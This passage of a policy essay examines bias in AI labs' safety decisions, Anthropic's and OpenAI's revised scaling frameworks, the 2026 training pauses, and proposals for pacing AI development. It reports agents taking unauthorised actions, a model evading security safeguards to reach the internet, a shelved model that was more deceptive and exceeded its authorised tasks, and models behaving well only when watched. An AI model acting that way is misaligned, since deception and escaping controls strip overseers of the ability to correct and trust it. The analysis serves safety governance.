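An engineer deciding whether a model is safe enough faces a similar task to those students. The evidence is long and ambiguous, and one conclusion suits the engineer's side better. The students got their biases from a role assigned minutes earlier, while an engineer may have spent years at a company and own shares in it.

Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 California civil cases that went to trial, in which lawyers and clients often turned down settlement offers that were better than what they got in court. Plaintiffs made this mistake in 61 percent of cases and lost an average of $43,100. Defendants made it in only 24 percent, but their average loss was $1.14 million. More experienced lawyers did no better. The study covers only cases that failed to settle, so it overstates how often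 lawyers misjudge. But the defendants' record is a useful warning for AI companies, because defendants were usually right to be confident but lost a lot of money when they were wrong.

Auditors have a conflict of interest similar to that of a company testing its own model, because the client they check also pays them. In a study described by the trade magazine CFO, students playing the auditors of a company for sale valued it 30 percent higher than other groups did, even though they were offered a reward for accuracy. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found that people's private judgements moved with their public ones, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the gradual process behind such errors "moral seduction"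 and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. A safety team could therefore approve a dangerous model while sincerely believing it is safe.

These studies also differ from AI companies in important ways. The students were assigned roles at random, so the roles must have caused the difference in opinion. AI researchers choose their employers, so someone at a frontier developer may be optimistic because of the job, or may have taken the job because they were already optimistic. AI researchers would also risk their own lives by being wrong about extinction, which should give them a stronger reason to be accurate than a student with a dollar at stake. Stark and Milyavsky do mention an experiment in which a €100 reward failed to reduce the bias, but that result may not hold when people's lives are at stake.

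A gap of nearly half an award also doesn't imply that companies underestimate the risk of catastrophe by half. Hubinger's estimate shows that people who work for a developer can still see great danger and say so, though without the job he might have said 10 percent or 30. But when a decision is close, even a small bias can lead a company to release rather than delay.

The experiments suggest some precautions. The 1995 version is based on the idea that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. A company could therefore have testers write down which results would stop a release before they see results or learn the launch date. It could also ask the team that wants to release a model to list the weaknesses in its own safety case. But listing weaknesses may work less well when more is at stake. Stark and Milyavsky tried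 it with 468 law students playing lawyers, and it reduced the bias in their predictions but not in their views of what was fair. Researchers who had earlier tried it with practising lawyers in real cases found no benefit, and suspected that the lawyers had too much invested in the outcome. Testers who don't gain from a release would be a stronger safeguard.

### Who stays to decide

A company's collective judgement can also change without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical company of 100 people, fifty put the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent, thirty at 10 percent and twenty at 40 percent, for an average of 12 percent. If the twenty most worried people resign, as Coxon did and as Bengio urges others to do, the average among those who remain falls to 5 percent, even though the evidence is the same.

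This happens between companies as well. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take a risky step only because they judged it a bad idea early on and never developed the ability. A vote among those who can take the step excludes these people, which makes the result more likely to favour going ahead. In the example with five developers, anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build would have no frontier model and so no vote. The curse is probably worse than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that developers are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

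Nobody knows how strongly this selection affects real AI companies. Selection can also make a company's staff more worried about danger. Anthropic has hired many people because they cared about safety, so its staff may worry more than the average engineer. The people who leave a company may also be the ones who have misjudged the danger, in which case the average judgement of those who stay is more accurate.

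### Outside critics have biases too

The same reasoning applies to people who warn about AI for a living. A critic may have raised money, built a following or given up a well-paid job based on a high estimate of the danger, and would find it painful to lower that estimate. Critics usually have less money at stake than companies do, but the students in the accident experiments had only a few dollars at stake, and having a side was still enough to affect their judgement. Critics who have read about self-serving bias may also notice it more readily in companies than in themselves.

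Selection affects critics as well. In the imaginary company, the twenty people who resigned put the risk at 40 percent on average. A journalist who interviewed only them would get as distorted a picture as one who interviewed only the people who stayed.

Companies' and critics' mistakes have different consequences, because only the companies can release a dangerous model. But a critic's bias can also harm strangers. If governments or companies listen to critics who exaggerate the danger, patients may wait longer for treatments.

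Some critics' views are also hard to disprove. The colleague who explains away the falling number of incidents may be right, but could give the same explanation however few incidents there were. Such a critic should say in advance what evidence would be reassuring. For example, researchers might study a model's inner workings and correctly predict, before testing it, when it will misbehave. A model would find that hard to fake by behaving well only when watched.

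## Promises to stop, and the delays that developers have made

Developers have tried to settle some of these arguments in advance by stating in their safety frameworks when they would halt their work. If a company writes down its conditions for stopping before it has a valuable model to sell, it should find them harder to argue away later. But because the company sets its own rules, it can also change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

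### Anthropic's promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed its models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own.

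Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models before it could follow the safety procedures for their level. It planned to test its models every three months and each time their effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning while effective compute could still grow sixfold before a model became dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning in one test would therefore still be within that sixfold margin at the next.

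If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training and study the model. It could resume training if it found that the test had been too cautious. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would secure its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and consider deleting them.

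Under the policy, Anthropic also said it would manage its finances so that it could support a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It added in a footnote that other companies having dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one. Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development, and only in consultation with governments. The company said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming similar proposals from the British government, that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

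Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, in the second version of its policy. This version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research centre GovAI. Anthropic put this clause in a footnote, and many people continued to believe that the promise to pause was binding.

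### The promise since February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For more capable models, it now recommends that the industry adopt stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a hostile state from stealing the weights, but says it cannot commit to adopting them alone.

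An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay. It covers "highly capable" models, which for AI research means models that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused in all of the following situations if its safeguards weren't ready, except in an extreme emergency.

| Situation | What Anthropic now promises |
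|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals have or will soon have such models, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
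| Rivals have or will soon have such models, and Anthropic lacks that evidence for at least one of them | No promise to delay |

The last row is the most likely of the three, because frontier developers are so close together and can see so little of each other's work. The promise in the first row could also lapse quickly, because the policy doesn't define a significant lead. Suppose Anthropic built a highly capable model four months before anyone else could, and needed six months to make it safe. If it set the threshold for a significant lead at two months, it would wait two months, until its lead had shrunk to that threshold, and could then go ahead with four months of safety work still to do.

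Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's precaution if it works much better than Anthropic's own and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This fits the pattern of the race to the top, in which cheap precautions spread more easily than long delays.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could pause, but the new policy's governance commitments include no equivalent. That matters more now that Anthropic has committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing power. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, even if the policy doesn't require it. A company always has that freedom, so only people who already trust Anthropic to use it will find the clarification reassuring.

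### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason for the change is the argument for staying in front, which is that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused alone. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the company might then have to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and the requirement to show how Anthropic had dealt with the risks of a model that crossed it.

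The timing looks bad, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation. A threshold is a poor trigger for a pause if nobody can confidently say whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, takes significant responsibility for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he points out that the company could always revise the policy. But he concedes that people could easily see it as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

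Readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were harsher in the online discussion below it. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. Another said people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. A more basic objection was that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the condition at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He said that in his own writing he had always presented such commitments as a step towards regulation, and had generally discussed escape clauses.

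Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate how much its model added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was best. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

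They also explain that if Anthropic had broken its promise to pause, it would have faced public scrutiny and possibly regulators. If it had kept the promise, the pause would have shown the world that the company believed the danger was serious. Publishing a report that describes the risk as unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect.

Dropping the promise makes most sense if Anthropic was certain to break it. But nine months after dropping it, the company voluntarily delayed a training run, so it could probably have kept a narrower promise, such as stopping training for up to two months whenever a test showed warning signs. Williams and Freund suggest other commitments that would place little burden on the company, such as a minimum number of staff working on its published safety goals.

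If the trouble is that rivals won't stop, a law could make them. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the AI companies had caused the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund make a milder criticism, that Anthropic has taken some steps to support regulation but fewer than its own reasoning calls for.

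### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. Models that reach High need sufficient safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development. A Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

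OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

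The reasoning is that a careless release raises the danger to everyone whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much good its own safeguards can do. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only half of them. Most people whom OpenAI refuses could then get the same help from the rival. But if OpenAI responded by stopping only 60 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, and anyone refused by one model would have a good chance of getting help from the other. The clause stops OpenAI from having the worst safeguards, but how far they could fall depends on the worst rival's safeguards and on OpenAI's own judgement of the added risk.

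OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI can relax its rules only after confirming that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system. Anthropic's promise to delay lapses as soon as the company stops believing it has a significant lead, even if no rival has done anything careless.

A forum post from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't fully specify the level of assurance. The post also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. According to the framework, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level.

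### What developers have stopped, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed or stopped work for the sake of safety, mostly in 2026.

| Delay | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first Claude, 2022–23 | Fear of setting off a race | Public release | Research | About six months |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking ability | General release | Use by selected partners | About two months, until a safer version came out |
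| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Possible Critical hacking ability, and the Hugging Face break-in | New model training, and work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Other research | Two weeks for training; longer for Astra's release |
| Anthropic's training, summer 2026 | Its agents' unauthorised actions | Cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Other training | Several weeks; longer for some tasks |
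| OpenAI's most powerful models, September 2026 | A model's unauthorised internet access | Training of those models | Sales of existing models | Not given |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in alignment tests | A release planned for October | Work on a successor | Shelved; the successor came out in November |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pre-training | Research | At least six weeks |

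Before Anthropic had a scaling policy, it held back the release of its first Claude model. The race it feared began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had not announced the delay, so OpenAI had no public example to follow.

Claude Mythos Preview was a much more public case. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic said in early April 2026 that it would not release the model publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic had dropped all references to hacking in its new policy six weeks earlier, as Williams and Freund point out, so it withheld the model over a danger that its framework no longer covered. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with filters.

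OpenAI's handling of Astra came closer to how safety frameworks are meant to work. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company slowed the model's development, as its framework required, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. But OpenAI had expected to finish updating the framework before this point. On 18 August it said it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical.

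OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's first pause in AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI has not been entirely clear about what triggered the pause. It told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in specifically, but two weeks later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", although other work continued. When Astra was ready, OpenAI gave it first to a small group that included the US government and companies in a cybersecurity programme.

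Some of the burden on OpenAI will continue after the pause ends. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a new system for monitoring models that use tools during training and testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

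A few days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic had said that its safeguards meant it did not need to pause its most capable models. On 1 September, it said that it had paused some training too (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). It had stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after incidents that it disclosed in July, and had briefly stopped its internal tests. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

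Part of Anthropic's training had therefore probably already stopped when the company said it did not need to pause. Both can be true, because pausing some practice environments is a much smaller step than pausing a whole model. But outsiders could not tell at the time which company was being more careful.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about both companies. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), he calls the pauses a good first step but says the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions, and that serious preventative controls still seem to be missing. Both companies asked METR to review their incidents, but soon afterwards Anthropic reportedly left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing of a new model, Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access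 to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this had never happened with an Anthropic model before.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The model was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

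OpenAI made a sacrifice by shelving a model that customers were expecting. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two of sales of an improved model. It also had a commercial reason to hold the shelved model back, because a deceptive model that ignores its instructions would have annoyed customers.

### Anthropic's move from November to January

Anthropic's latest delay is unusual because the company says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. The company therefore moved the start of pre-training from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay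 if it was not satisfied with its progress by then (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

Eadicicco reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which would reduce its sales immediately. But the paragraph that StanislavKrym quotes mentions only a pause in pre-training, which would affect sales months later, when the new model would have been ready.

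One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pre-training one set of models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on post-training. Another reader thought a fake delay would be too risky because an employee would probably expose it. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could settle the question by comparing the original training schedule with how the company used its chips between November and January.

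### Whether rivals followed

When Anthropic disclosed its training pause in September, Nolan counted it as only the second leading developer to do so, after OpenAI. Each company had paused some work that summer after its own agents misbehaved, so the timing does not show that either copied the other. Some people in the industry credited the employees' open letter on pacing instead. The risk of losing staff may also have played a part. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause.

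There is better evidence that less disruptive precautions spread between developers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and OpenAI did much the same with Astra in September. A limited release like this postpones some sales, but it still brings in some customers and lets the developer keep working.

On the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz does not mention a similar delay by OpenAI.

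Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. One day's trading is weak evidence, and other news may have moved the price, but the rise counts against the idea that shareholders punish every delay. They may also have expected this one to cost the company little.

### What six weeks and 14 days achieve

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later as a result. Both can be right, because a company can lose six weeks of its lead in releasing a particular model while slowing its research by much less.

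Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is an experiment that applies to each model that "advances the frontier". Lifland estimates its effect at about two weeks for the superhuman AI researcher, a system that matches the best human researchers and fully automates their work, and about four weeks for top-expert-dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work. Both estimates assume that Anthropic keeps up the waiting period the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

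These figures are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the pre-training delay does not include Anthropic's other measures. A reader of StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which could slow it further.

A simplified calculation helps to explain why the pre-training delay achieves so little. Suppose a new model would let researchers work *g* times as fast as they do now, but they get it *d* days late. In those *d* days, they still do the work that would have taken *d*/*g* days with the new model. The next milestone therefore slips by only

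*d*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

| How much the new model speeds up research | Slip if it arrives 14 days late | Slip if it arrives 42 days late |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.8 days | 2.4 days |
| 10% | 1.3 days | 3.8 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 14 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 21 days |

In this calculation, if the missing model would have made research about 5 to 8 percent faster, a six-week delay has the effect that Lifland estimates. A new model might well help more than that, but the company can make up some of the loss by continuing to improve the current model through post-training, using the idle chips for experiments, and starting the postponed run with better methods. A developer that stopped all this work for six weeks would lose nearly the full six weeks.

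The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again with each new model. If each new model made research 50 percent faster, three 14-day waits would delay research by a total of 14 days, and six would delay it by 28, because work would continue at the slower pace during each wait. These totals match Lifland's medians only because of the numbers chosen here, and his own model is much more detailed. Anthropic's rule could also cause less delay than he estimates if the company decides that many of its smaller improvements do not advance the frontier.

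The same 14 days will also set Anthropic back further as its models get better at research. Anthropic loses less than a day of progress if a new model speeds up research by 6 percent, but a week if the model doubles the speed. It will therefore lose the most progress under this rule when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when a rival without such a rule could pull ahead fastest. Anthropic has so far promised only an experiment, and it would be under great pressure to end it.

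A delay can have benefits other than slower progress. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the company's August pause that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Anthropic's six-week delay could be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. For example, better security could stop a less careful developer from stealing the next model and catching up overnight. If the security and alignment work is unfinished in January, Anthropic will have to choose between meeting its new standard and keeping to its schedule.

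## Agreements to slow down together

Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training applies only to Anthropic. Its rivals can use that time to catch up, and any of them would face the same problem if it delayed first. An agreement that covered all the developers, with a penalty for breaking it, could remove that problem.

### What a penalty does to the game

In the two-developer game, each developer gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose an enforced agreement takes 2 away from any developer that races.

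| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

If B slows down, A now gets 3 by slowing down and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and −1 by racing. Slowing down is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so they can both slow down without trusting each other. Each then gets 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

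Without the agreement, a developer gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, so any penalty above 1 is enough to deter racing if every breach is detected. If inspectors catch only some breaches, the penalty has to be larger. A penalty of 2 no longer deters racing once the chance of detection falls to a half, because the expected penalty is then only 1. With a one in ten chance of detection, the penalty would have to be above 10.

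A workable agreement therefore needs a limit that outsiders can measure, a good chance of detecting breaches, and a penalty larger than what a developer would gain by racing. It also has to cover every serious competitor. If only A faces the penalty, A slows down, B races, and A gets 0, less than the 1 it would get if both raced. Many Americans fear this outcome if their companies slow down and China's do not.

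### The petition and the endorsements

The employees' open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked for tools for pacing AI development rather than an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about when to slow down could all sign. Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

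Some signatories wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a burst of AI self-improvement to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers must coordinate to survive it. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments might tolerate catastrophic risks for fear of falling behind.

The heads of the leading companies endorsed pacing within nine hours of each other on 12 September. As Berkowitz recounts, Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of these three statements included a limit, a date or a penalty.

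Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevented this. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, but the other two steps require others to agree.

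Leicht thinks the main obstacle to pacing is that nobody knows what it means in practice. Opponents can then accuse its supporters of holding positions they don't hold, and supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would bring. By the end of November, several people had proposed specific rules.

### Inspectors inside the company

An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect violations, which embedded evaluators would provide. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to assess both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. He points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

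Lifland and colleagues describe a range of access that an evaluator could have to an AI company, starting with public information and answers to set questions. With more access, an evaluator might use company systems as an employee would, work inside the company, or directly measure how it uses its chips. They also suggest that AI systems could do part of the auditing. A company would have less reason to fear that its secrets would reach a rival, because it could shut such an auditor down afterwards and wipe its memory.

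Evaluators can discover a breach but cannot punish it. A company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away, and if it chooses and pays them, they may judge it leniently, as auditors do their clients. Amodei's proposals for legislation would require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to measure than safety or progress. Larsen and Dean suggest that each company log every job run on its chips, with the user, the chip type and the hours used. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. It would then publish the share of computing power used by each group, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

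Sorting the jobs is the hardest part, because much research makes models both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capabilities at all as capability work. They argue that most other limits would need similar records, because without them a company could obey a rule on some of its chips and hide what it did with the rest.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues proposed minimum shares of computing power for certain uses instead of a cap. For example, a company would use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. It could not train on its customers' data or buy data that other companies had generated with AI, because either would let it use the customer share to support capability research.

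To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, Lifland and colleagues would require a company to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent. A company that slipped in capability work would fund it alone but share the benefit with every competitor. But companies might then keep their best secret methods out of the safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant to their real models. The proposal would therefore start at about 5 percent and raise the share only if the arrangement worked.

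Requiring AI companies to use 100 percent of their computing power to serve customers would amount to a pause. Even that would leave gaps, because companies could generate training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

### Waiting periods set by law

In his second essay, Amodei recommended a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. According to the passage Lifland quotes, a government agency could extend this period substantially. It would apply only to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities".

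Developers often use a model internally before they sell it. A long enough waiting period would reverse that order, so the public would see what a model could do before the developer used it to build the next one. Lifland and colleagues point out that people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly could easily accept the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

Auditors would still have to decide when a model was helping with AI research. For example, a programmer might ask it to fix a bug in software that both runs a product and trains new models. A developer could also get around the words "significantly greater" by making many small improvements and saying that none was significant. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, assuming it covers every small improvement.

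### Proof of safety or a simple limit

A government could instead let developers go as fast as they like, provided they show that each model is safe. A developer would write a safety case, an argument that the model will not cause serious harm or escape human control, and would have to stop if outside auditors found it unconvincing. Amodei favours a version of this in which developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials could not make them secretly or arbitrarily.

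In August, Lifland and colleagues called a well-run system of this kind ideal. A fixed limit on computing power provides most of its delay while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research. Safety cases also give developers a reason to take specific precautions, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves or choosing a slower design whose reasoning people can read.

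They gave an example of how low the standard might have to be. Suppose assessors think the dangerous period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance that AI takes over. With good safety rules, the United States might cut that chance to 40 percent while staying ahead of China. If three companies shared the risk, each could run about a 1 percent risk per month, for a total of 42 percent over 18 months. Aviation regulators, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

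By November, Westover (2026), a member of the same group, opposed starting with safety cases. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to say yes. He thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously, but with the auditors' approval.

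Even a perfect test would not satisfy him. Someone less careful could still steal the methods of a developer that passed. A developer might also discover the danger too late to stop. And a rule that punishes bad test results gives developers a reason to avoid the tests most likely to reveal bad behaviour.

Westover prefers cruder limits as a stopgap. He suggests a six-month waiting period, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research, or a cap on research computing at zero or 10 percent of what companies were using at the end of 2026. The same rules would apply to every company, so an official could not easily favour one. They would also start immediately, and a rival can more easily believe a company that has already slowed down than one that promises to stop later.

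The evidence on testing supports Westover for now. Many models can distinguish tests from real use, and the people who judge a safety case may have an interest in the result. But to decide when to lift a cap, a government would eventually need the science of risk assessment that safety cases require. Westover wants researchers to develop that science in the meantime, and Amodei already accepts one simple rule, the waiting period. They differ mostly on whether auditors could say no to a leading company in 2027.

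### Competition law

Companies can't simply agree on such limits among themselves, because competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally forbids rivals to agree to offer customers less. Six days after the endorsements of 12 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying customers across the country. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They cite the July letter as an early sign of the deal.

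Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, but accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. It isn't obvious that four executives made such an agreement by publicly praising the same idea, particularly as none of them named a speed. The suit may still make company lawyers nervous about the detailed talks that a real agreement would need.

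Good motives would not necessarily protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unreasonable. An agreement to share safety tests would be much easier to defend than one to delay products.

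Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies or at least enable them. AI companies have since asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase implies that the exemption would protect the companies from competitors.

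Business groups also disagree about whether companies need an exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether a joint slowdown would be ordinary safety cooperation or require special protection. One answer it offered them was that existing law can recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation.

A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies wouldn't need to make a deal with each other. Developers can also coordinate a little without an agreement. If each published audited figures on how much computing it uses for research, one could slow down, see whether the others followed, and speed up again if they didn't.

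### How much room the American lead allows

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only as much as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries allows. If they slow by more than that, Amodei writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and create a serious security risk.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the American companies stopped altogether. Chinese developers learn from American ones, partly by using methods that Americans discovered and partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

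On these estimates, a year's delay from the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose would use all the available room. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would use about two months of it by the time AI research is fully automated, and three and a half to five months by the time AI can do nearly all white-collar work. The waiting period, which is the rule Amodei prefers, therefore fits within a lead of about a year, but a five-month delay would be too long if the lead is really four months.

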